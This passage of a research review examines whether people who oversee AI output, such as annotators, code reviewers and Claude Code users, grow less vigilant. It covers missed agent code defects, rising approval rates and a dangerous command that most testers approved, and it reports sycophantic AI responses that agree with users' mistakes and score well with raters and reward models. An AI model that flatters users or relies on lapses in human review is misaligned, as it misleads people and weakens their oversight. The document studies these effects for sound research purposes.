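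In the model, a more accurate algorithm can make the recruiter's decisions worse or better, depending on how much a check costs. Suppose half the candidates are good and a check costs a tenth of the value of a correct decision. With an algorithm that is right 75% of the time, the recruiter checks 80% of candidates and gets 1% of decisions wrong. With one that is right 85% of the time, the recruiter checks only 49% and gets 1.6% wrong. If a check instead costs a quarter of the value of a correct decision, the same improvement in the algorithm cuts errors from about 6.3% to 5.5%.

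The recruiter in this model acts sensibly, much like the rater who skips checks because someone else bears the consequences of missed flaws. The model's weakest assumption is that a check always reveals the truth. Recruiters who worked alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so real recruiters often could not find the right answer however hard they tried.

### How strong the recruiter result is

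The HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua is a postdoctoral researcher, calls the findings "clear and striking" in its article *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* But the difference in correct decisions was one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The 75% group did better on a second measure, planned in advance, that also gave credit for being confident when right, but that difference was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). The evidence for the differences in time and in following the advice is much stronger.

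The economist Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that recruiters with the 85% algorithm would have done far better by accepting all its recommendations, because their own judgement lowered accuracy from 85% to about 74%. On this view, they were too vigilant, and the employer should have taken them out of the task. Collins also notes that the instructions described one algorithm as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", and the other as performing "well" and making "some mistakes". This wording may have affected recruiters more than the percentages did, and Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate.

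The 75% algorithm's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Judging very roughly from the published rates, recruiters overrode about half of the 85% algorithm's wrong recommendations and nearly all of the 75% algorithm's. People who get only 72% of decisions right on their own would be unlikely to catch nearly all of an algorithm's errors unless many were obvious. If so, easier mistakes explain part of the apparent difference in vigilance. Giving every group the same wrong recommendations would have been a cleaner test.

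### Later experiments with advice and labels

A larger and more recent experiment found the same reduction in effort without the harm. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked online participants to judge whether statements were true, and showed them GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each one was. Participants spent less time on a statement when the model's confidence was high, but the information from the estimates more than made up for the lost effort. They classified 72.3% of statements correctly with the estimates and 68.9% without them.

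Like the recruiters, they would often have done better to defer to the model. When the model was confident, they were right less often than the model alone, mostly because they trusted their own knowledge too much. The most accurate arrangement, at 74.9%, used the model's answer when its confidence was high and sent the other cases to people. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, adding people to this task would have almost no benefit. Their results make it hard to argue that better AI generally makes people and AI together less accurate, although people's loss of effort could be larger on other tasks.

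*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a run of good outputs changes how people treat the next one, which neither experiment above did. Its 2,784 annotators did a task close to ordinary data labelling. Every annotator saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and said whether the figure was correct. The first three figures were all correct for half of the annotators and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then saw the same seven tables, four of them with errors.

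The first three figures made no meaningful difference to how many later errors people caught. The large sample makes this a strong null result, but three items is a short run. The annotators also apparently got no feedback, so someone who missed the early errors would have had much the same experience as someone who was shown none. They could easily have missed them, because annotators caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the labelling rules, compared with 82% of simple slips in the digits.

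Annotators who had to type in the right figure for each one they rejected made fewer rejections and let more errors through. A labelling interface that makes rejecting more work than approving could therefore push labels towards approval even if raters are fully alert. People with a favourable view of AI also missed more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators had no clear effect.

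Collecting several labels for each item won't always correct such a bias. In the labelling experiments of *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), both individual annotators and the crowd as a whole missed more targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment where 10% of items were targets, the typical annotator missed more than half of them, and pooling the labels made the result worse. To see why, suppose five people judge each item independently and the majority decides. The majority misses about 16% of targets if each person misses 30%, but about 59% if each person misses 55%.

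### Programmers and code that looks fine

Programmers also lean towards approval, even without first seeing a long run of good outputs. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short AI-written statements of conditions that a function's result must satisfy. Half of the statements were wrong. The programmers judged 74% of the correct statements accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

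Those rates correspond to a sensitivity (d') of about 0.6 and a criterion (c) of about 0.3. With half of the items wrong, the best criterion would be 0 if misses and false alarms were equally bad, so the programmers were too lenient as well as poor at telling right from wrong. Adding a plain-English explanation didn't help overall, and people were more confident with a poor explanation than with none. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display people use to check an AI agent's steps, with a similar result. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

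In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what people do when they miss an error. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had stopped checking. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started paying attention again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

The researchers then had 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, the code had a silent defect but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before finishing. In the remaining two, the code failed those checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Each participant did three tasks, one of each kind, saw the results, and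 then did three more with the kinds in the same order.

This experiment varied whether the code was right and whether a failure was visible, and the recruiter study varied the quality of advice. Neither varied flattery, so the results provide little evidence about outputs that please people by agreeing with them.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Careful checking probably explains some of that difference, but repairing a bug also takes time, so five more minutes on the other tasks might not have led participants to fix those defects.

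In 65 of the 71 misses, participants did some checking beyond what the task required. But in 23 cases the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in five of those they looked at the evidence without realizing what it meant.

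Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Part of the failure was therefore a lack of the skill needed to find the defects, which greater vigilance would not have supplied.

### What happens after a visible failure

The result most relevant to raters concerns the order of the tasks. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time and that a single success may be enough to undo the effect. (The paper's counts are off by one. Its overall rates imply 14 fixes after a visible failure, and its significance test fits 13 of 24.)

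The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.046), but all 11 tasks in the low group came from just six participants. Each round had three tasks, so a correct task could come between the failure and the silent defect only if the defect came last. These six participants therefore always reached the defect at the end of a round, when they may have been tired or keen to finish, whereas some participants in the other group reached it second.

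The tasks also varied widely in difficulty. Participants fixed the billing defect in 9 of 12 attempts, but fixed a scheduling defect that merged back-to-back classes in only 1 of 12. The gap between the two sequences remained after adjusting for each task's average difficulty, but each average comes from just 11 or 12 attempts, and only two of the six tasks appeared in both sequences.

Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40% of those that came after, which suggests that seeing a failure didn't make them more careful in general. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because "before" refers to the order within a round. By the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure, so half of the "before" tasks also came after one.

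The improvement between rounds is harder to reconcile with a rapid loss of attention. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had performed, and some learned that work they had been sure of was wrong. One participant said this suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". In the second round, participants were better at recognizing a defect when they saw evidence of it, but they didn't check more often, and their confidence barely changed.

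Learning about a missed error may have a more lasting effect than seeing an obvious one, since it shows people that their usual checks aren't good enough. Practice with the tasks could explain the improvement just as well, and no group went without feedback. The first explanation would also fit the null result of Beck and colleagues, whose annotators saw early errors but apparently never learned which ones they had missed.

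Even if the sequence effect is real, it only partly supports the hypothesis about raters. An effect that disappears after one good output would leave most raters at their ordinary level of scrutiny nearly all the time, and that level would fall little further over the following months. The agent's code was also wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, so nobody in the experiment had the long experience of reliable work that is supposed to dull attention. Testing the hypothesis requires records of the same reviewers over months, such as those that open-source projects keep.

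## Open-source reviewers who approve more agent-written code over time

Open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub keep a public record of who reviewed each change and what they decided. People propose changes to a project's code by opening a pull request, which shows the changed lines for the project to accept, or merge. A reviewer can approve the pull request, ask for changes or only comment, and can attach comments to particular lines. AI coding agents now open pull requests too, so the record also shows how the same people judge AI work over weeks or months.

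In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues used this record to ask whether reviewers grow more lenient towards agents. Their data came from AIDev, a collection that Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). AIDev identifies agents' work by traces such as a branch name starting with "codex/". Yu and colleagues studied the 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 agent pull requests. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months, ending in July 2025.

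The study addresses the second link of the hypothesis, whether people check less after long exposure. It doesn't test the later links, because it tracks approvals only within the project, not their effect on a reward model.

### Two measures of the same rise

In their first analysis, Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's record at its midpoint in time. Reviewers approved in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones, or about one extra approval in every 15 reviews. A shift this large across 400 people is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001). Individual records are much noisier because half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, and with so few, the two halves would often differ by 20 percentage points by chance alone. Overall, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change.

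The second analysis put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths and pooled the tenths across reviewers. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

The rise of 14.5 points is mostly the same trend as the rise of 6.7, measured between its two ends. The first five tenths average 29.3% and the last five 36.7%, close to the figures from the first analysis. The samples may also differ. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same 400 reviewers, reports almost identical figures for the tenths using only the 173 people with at least 20 reviews. The 6.7-point rise better summarizes how a typical reviewer changed.

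Most reviews neither approved the code nor asked for changes, and one pull request can receive several reviews, so an approval rate near 30% doesn't mean that reviewers rejected most of the code. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 4.94 reviews per GitHub Copilot pull request, in a sample of AIDev pull requests that had drawn a response. A reviewer who comments twice and then approves has an approval rate of 33%, while one who comments once and then approves has a rate of 50%, although both approved the code. So part of the rise could come from shorter discussions, without reviewers approving more pull requests.

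### Fewer comments and longer delays

Yu and colleagues also counted comments on particular lines, because approval rates alone don't measure how closely reviewers looked. These comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last, a drop of 22%, and the number of words in them fell by 28%. Reviewers whose approval rate rose more also tended to cut their comments more, with a correlation of −0.556. Yu and colleagues consider this the best evidence that reviewers were inspecting less. They argue that someone who had merely come to trust the agent would approve more but look just as closely.

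The comment counts add less evidence to the approval rates than they seem to, because reviewers have little reason to comment on code they are happy to approve. If approvals carried no line comments, the 72.1% of reviews in the first tenth that were not approvals would have averaged 1.40 comments each. At that same average, the drop in their share to 57.6% would alone lower the overall figure to 0.81 comments per review, almost exactly what Yu and colleagues observed. Some approvals do carry comments, so the shift toward approvals probably explains less of the decline than this calculation suggests. The correlation has the same weakness, because a reviewer who happens to approve more in the second half will usually have written fewer comments in it.

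The follow-up supports this reading. Yu, Liu and Zhang found that comments averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. Four measures of how informative the comments were, including how often they referred to specific code and how varied their vocabulary was, also showed no steady decline. Reviewers who still commented apparently did so as carefully as before. They may have been reading less thoroughly and finding fewer problems, but the comments can't show that.

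The median time between the opening of a pull request and a review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half. That interval includes the time before the reviewer starts reading, so the increase doesn't necessarily reflect slower, more careful reading. Someone could ignore a pull request overnight and approve it in 30 seconds. The delay would also grow if later reviews more often came after a round of revisions. Yu and colleagues conclude that pull requests waited longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time inspecting them. The longer wait is plausible, but they had no measure of inspection time.

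### Testing the rival explanations

The rise in approvals might reflect something that changed for everybody during 2025, such as better agents. To check, Yu and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from the date and the number of reviews the person had already done. The number of past reviews predicted approval, while the date mostly didn't. But a person's review count rises with the date, and with so few reviews per person, the regressions have little data to separate the two effects.

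Experience could also raise approval without any loss of scrutiny. Copilot and another agent, Devin, open pull requests under their own accounts, so the reviewer may be the person who assigned the job. With practice, that person may learn which jobs suit the agent and how to describe them. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 26% of people's comments on agent pull requests were commands to an AI agent, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones in the same projects. A reviewer who has learned to give better instructions at the start would need fewer such commands later, and so would leave fewer comments.

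Easier work is a less likely explanation. The typical size of agents' pull requests barely changed from month to month. Size is a crude measure of difficulty, and the type of task also matters a lot. According to Pinna and colleagues, projects accepted 82% of documentation changes but only 66% of new features. Both Copilot and Devin moved towards new features over time, which should have made approval harder to get.

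Reviewers might also have become more lenient about all code. Yu and colleagues checked this with 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the time for agents and 37.8% for people. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents. (The gap was wider still in July, but that month had only 207 reviews of human-written code.)

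This is good evidence against general leniency, but it is equally consistent with reviewers growing complacent about agents and with agents becoming more competent. The comparison also doesn't follow the same reviewers, because only 26 had enough reviews of agent code in both periods, or the same agents. In the sample that Pinna and colleagues used, only Devin's pull requests go back to January, and the other agents' pull requests start between late February and mid-May. The study doesn't explain why approval of human-written code fell, though that fall accounts for a good part of the gap.

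The results for individual agents are less uniform than the overall rise suggests:

| Agent | Reviewers | Approval in early half | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only Copilot's interval excludes zero. The other agents' intervals are consistent with either a substantial rise or none, so they don't show that the effect is limited to Copilot. Among the 108 people who had reviewed more than one agent, the average rises for Copilot, Devin and Codex were all between 8 and 10 points, but hardly any of those people had reviewed two agents often enough for a direct comparison.

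The result for Copilot matters most, and it covers a short period. Pinna and colleagues date Copilot's first pull requests in the data to 19 May 2025, 11 weeks before the data end, so the clearest evidence of change comes from people's first few weeks with a new tool, when they were presumably still learning to use it. Over the same weeks, the share of Copilot's pull requests that projects merged stayed roughly flat. Pinna and colleagues used a different selection of pull requests and reviewers, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they make it more plausible that reviewers were reaching the same decisions with less discussion.

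### Fewer faults or less scrutiny

Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents improved. All four agents in the table received updates during 2025.

If the code averaged 1.01 faults per review at first and 0.79 later, a reviewer who found every fault and wrote one comment about each would write 22% fewer comments. The reviewer would also approve more pull requests, because more of them would have no faults. Among reviewers like this, those whose agents improved most would show both the largest rise in approval and the largest fall in comments. This would produce the negative correlation even though no reviewer had become less vigilant.

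If the code stays the same and the reviewer starts to overlook 22% of the faults, comments fall and approvals rise, just as they would if the code improved and the reviewer stayed the same. We can't calculate sensitivity and criterion without knowing which pull requests were flawed. Even if reviewers did read less, better code could have justified it.

Yu and colleagues show that repeat reviewers approved more often and commented less. They favour "reflexive habituation under growing workload" as the explanation, and recommend measures such as rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. The case for habituation is weak, because it rests mainly on the drop in comments, which fewer faults in the code would also explain.

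Yu and colleagues studied people who still wrote reviews, and who may have been more careful than average. Their data wouldn't show the most complete loss of scrutiny, which is merging code without any review. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that only 24.2% of agent pull requests in the same collection received a formal review, and that projects merged 57.7% of the accepted ones within six minutes. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a trace.

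### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the downsides of less review. The study followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and by the end of the study about 90% of them were labeled as AI-authored.

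The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. But reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests, and they didn't become more common in a developer's work after that developer started using AI. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change.

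These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that quality didn't decline at all. He et al. point out that reverts miss many defects, outages and long-term maintenance problems, and that reverts make up a smaller share of output as output grows. People also have to notice a fault before they can revert it, so a company that reads less of its code might revert less of it too. Automated reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, may have caught some of the faults that people stopped looking for.

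The company's data also suggest a simpler reason for the extra approvals, which is that the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have spread a fixed amount of careful attention over more work, which would happen even if the new code were no more agreeable than the old. AI-authored changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a similar result from Zhong and colleagues, who found 11.8% more rounds of human review for AI-generated code across 278,790 review conversations.

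### Users who approve everything and interrupt more

People who use a coding agent directly can also supervise it by stopping it while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined usage data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default required approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

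Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. If so, approval rates could rise while oversight stayed constant or even increased. But someone who approves every action separately has little need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise after the switch to automatic approval even if people were paying less attention. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with faults. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing context or corrections, but another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

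The trend also compares people with different levels of experience, so it doesn't show that individual users changed. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

Later data from the company are less reassuring. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they were evidently still judging some of its work. A high approval rate was to be expected because most of the actions were probably safe. The company therefore ran a test with a known right answer. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced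 one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

13.6% of the testers refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Unlike the GitHub reviews, this test measures missed flaws directly, and the decline is what the hypothesis predicts after a long run of harmless requests. However, Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check, and the testers weren't risking their own files, which may have made them careless. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. No group answered as many requests from an agent that made frequent mistakes, so the decline could be due to tiredness as easily as to the agent's good behaviour.

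## Whether raters and users favour and trust answers that agree with them

The reviewers and programmers in the studies so far judged work that looked fine but didn't endorse their opinions. When an answer does endorse a person's opinion, they may also approve it because they like it. Most research on sycophancy measures how much people like such answers, not whether they stop checking them.

### What one preference dataset rewards

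Several researchers had suspected that raters favour agreement before Sharma and colleagues tested the idea on hh-rlhf, the preference pairs that Bai and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers at Anthropic. They sampled 15,000 pairs from the part of the data about helpfulness. GPT-4 then compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or in closer agreement with the user. A feature scored +1 if the first response had more of it, −1 if the second did and 0 if they were level. Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the crowdworkers' choices:

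P(first response preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is a feature's score, each α is that feature's weight, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. If the responses are equal on every feature, the sum is 0 and the probability is 50%.

The regression predicted the preferred response 71.3% of the time on pairs left out of its training data. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data was right about 72% of the time, so the 23 features seem to describe the crowdworkers' preferences about as well as a full reward model did.

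No single feature shifted the probability that raters would prefer a response by more than about six percentage points from 50%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to prefer a response. If truthfulness and agreement had equal weights, they would cancel out when one response was truthful and the other agreed with the user, and other qualities, such as tone, would determine which response raters preferred.

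This is weaker evidence of sycophancy than people often take it to be. GPT-4 was asked which response agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". A reply that suggests lentils to a vegetarian matches a stated preference, but it is also a good reply. The regression also gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong, so it can detect a general tendency to favour agreement but can't show how readily crowdworkers accepted falsehoods. It also pools labels from all dates, so it can't show whether that tendency grew over time.

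The experiment with 266 misconceptions avoids some of these problems because the user is supposed to be wrong every time. Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare the responses, and also scored them with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The sycophantic response scored higher than a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", for 95% of the misconceptions. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. The large gap between those two results suggests that bare corrections score poorly mainly because they explain nothing.

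The crowdworkers compared sycophantic responses only with explained corrections. They usually preferred the corrections too, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty groups by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true, and the yellow sun is in the hardest group. That group also includes debatable claims, such as the claim that people eat worse than they used to because of junk food. The researchers warn that some of their "misconceptions" may be true, so a few of the choices counted as sycophantic may have been reasonable.

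A newer test suggests that the pattern is common. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested public reward models on prompts that each contained a user's mistake. For each prompt, the models scored 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Because AI systems now supply some preference labels, this result can't be attributed to human raters' preferences alone.

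### What agreement does to trust

Raters might favour agreement and still distrust the model that produces it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) measured both reactions in two experiments about personal conflicts.

In the first experiment, 804 people each read about a dispute and imagined being the person who described it. The disputes came from an online forum whose readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI response that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

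People rated the quality of the agreeing AI's responses 9% higher in both experiments. They also trusted its performance 6% more in the first experiment and 8% more in the second, based on combined ratings of how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous it was. These differences are a little under half a point on a scale from 0 to 7. Participants were also 13% more willing to use the agreeing AI again. They described it as objective or fair about as often as they did the disagreeing one, which suggests that many of them took its agreement for an independent judgement.

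In the second experiment, however, the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have rated it lower because it condemned them, so the result may reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for agreement.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that neither agreed nor disagreed. In one of their studies, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two AIs. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI felt more emotionally supported, but they didn't rate its practical advice and new perspectives detectably higher.

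In another of their studies, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose which one they wanted to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it had understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. They seem to have preferred agreement without much misjudging its quality, and a rater with the same preference would produce biased labels even while paying full attention.

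The same team also ran a three-week study of 1,364 people. Participants had four conversations a week with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, while a control group had none. People who talked to the sycophantic AI found their conversations more helpful than people who talked to the neutral one did, and had stronger intentions to act on its advice. But of the measures taken after every conversation, only the feeling of being understood rose over the three weeks, and it also rose in the neutral group, though less steeply.

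Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the second link of the hypothesis, and it gives that link little support. If agreement gradually made people less vigilant, they should have become more willing to follow the advice from session to session. Instead, the extra willingness seems to have been there from the start. But twelve conversations are far fewer than a paid rater would read, so the study could have missed a slower change.

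Agreement may also increase trust only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. On average, participants rated their trust in the unmodified model at 4.26 out of 5, and in the version instructed to put accuracy first at 3.73. They did not trust the two versions instructed to be more sycophantic significantly more than the unmodified one, which already agreed with users' stated views on 72% to 80% of test questions (50% would be neutral).

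People may therefore penalise a model for being less agreeable than usual without favouring one that is more agreeable. That would weaken the pressure to make models more agreeable once they are agreeable enough. But the experiment had only about 50 people per version, so it could easily have missed gains as small as those Cheng and colleagues found with 800. The accuracy-first version may also have seemed colder, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of its tone from that of its disagreement.

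### When agreement lowers trust

Shapira and colleagues cite four works for the opposite view, that people find a system less trustworthy if it rarely challenges them. Some of the works support this view much better than others.

The clearest fall in trust appears in *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024). One hundred people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died, and after giving each answer could consult either standard ChatGPT or a version built to agree with them. They had to use the model for the first question and could choose whether to use it for the other two. Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeing version. Half of each group learned the right answer after each question. Among people with the agreeing version, self-reported trust fell significantly only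 in the half who learned the answers.

The measure of behaviour is seriously flawed because the agreeing version endorsed whatever the person had already said, so someone who followed it gave the same final answer as someone who ignored it. Sixteen people who never learned the right answers count as having trusted it throughout, but 15 of them said its answers were neither reliable nor accurate, so they had probably just kept their own. Trust may therefore have fallen more than the figures show, at least for a model whose agreement Carro acknowledges was highly exaggerated.

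Whether people find an agreeing chatbot authentic may depend on its tone. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted their opinion or kept presenting both sides, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. When the tone was complimentary, people found the agreeing chatbot less authentic than the balanced one (3.55 against 4.03 out of 7, on average). One participant compared the complimentary, agreeing version to a "yes man". When the tone was neutral, people found the agreeing chatbot more authentic (4.09 against 3.71).

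The study's evidence about trust is indirect, since it comes from a statistical model in which authenticity influences trust. Participants also saw little difference in tone between the chatbots, rating the complimentary one 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral one 4.81. If the finding holds up, people trust agreement most when it doesn't sound like flattery.

In the third study, trust didn't fall. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students repair faulty machine-learning models, once with a chatbot that confirmed their misconceptions and once with one that corrected them. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and about 5%, which was not distinguishable from zero, with the agreeing one. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference.

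The last of the four, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), analyses what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 1.3% of the discussions described a loss of trust, while about 10% expressed positive feelings. People who write about sycophancy have already noticed it, so these figures can't show how a typical user reacts.

Most of these results make sense together if trust depends on whether people can see that the agreement is worthless. Carro's participants wanted a fact but got their own guess back, and some then learned that the guess was wrong. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people had a stake in being right, and nothing in the conversation exposed an error. The students lacked the knowledge to recognize their chatbot's errors, so they had no reason to trust it less.

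A paid rater comparing two responses has an advantage over all these people. When one response agrees and the other corrects, the rater can see that they conflict and so at least has a reason to check. A user who clicks a thumbs-up after reading a single answer gets no such warning.

### When the rater wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who writes the prompt also labels the responses, which they call author-coupled labelling, than when independent raters label them. They give two reasons why a rater might choose an agreeing response over a true one. The rater may find agreement kinder to the user, whatever the rater believes, or may share the user's false belief and think the agreeing response is correct. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest under author-coupled labelling, because someone who sincerely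 states a misconception always believes it.

Suppose that raters who share a misconception choose the response that agrees with it 70% of the time, and that other raters choose that response 30% of the time. People judging answers to their own mistakes would then choose the agreeing response 70% of the time. Independent raters would choose it 38% of the time if one in five shared the mistake, and 62% of the time if four in five did. Using independent raters would thus reduce the preference for agreement a lot when the mistake is unusual, but only a little when it is common.

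Existing data don't settle the conjecture, and Shapira and colleagues did not test it. They point out that the hh-rlhf analysis fits the first reason, kindness to the user. But the crowdworkers who labelled hh-rlhf generally judged replies to their own messages, so the analysis fits the second reason equally well. The misconception experiment used independent raters, but some of them presumably believed the misconceptions themselves, since many were popular.

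In the two experiments by Cheng and colleagues, agreeable responses were rated 9% higher in quality both by people who imagined being in someone else's dispute and by people who discussed their own. This suggests that people don't need a real stake to prefer agreement. But it isn't a proper test, because the first group read one message while the second chatted for eight rounds, and those tasks differ in too many ways. A better test would record raters' beliefs in advance and have them judge responses both to their own messages and to strangers' messages on the same topics.

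One reason to doubt the conjecture is that crowdworkers who have to keep producing prompts may state views they don't hold, which would weaken the link between writing a prompt and believing what it says. Any flattery is also aimed at the writer, who, judging from Sun and Wang, may be put off by it. And writers know what they meant to ask, so replacing them with strangers could make labels worse in other ways.

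Even if the conjecture is right, raters would have the bias from their first day, so finding it would not support the hypothesis that agreeable outputs make them less vigilant.

### Liking an answer and checking it

A rater who picks a friendly but wrong response might have spotted the error and preferred the response anyway, or might never have checked for errors. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking raters, after they choose, whether either response contained a false statement. A rater who spotted the error but liked the agreement will say yes and identify it. Signal detection measures would also help, because liking agreement should raise a rater's criterion (c) without changing sensitivity (d'), whereas skipping the check should lower sensitivity.

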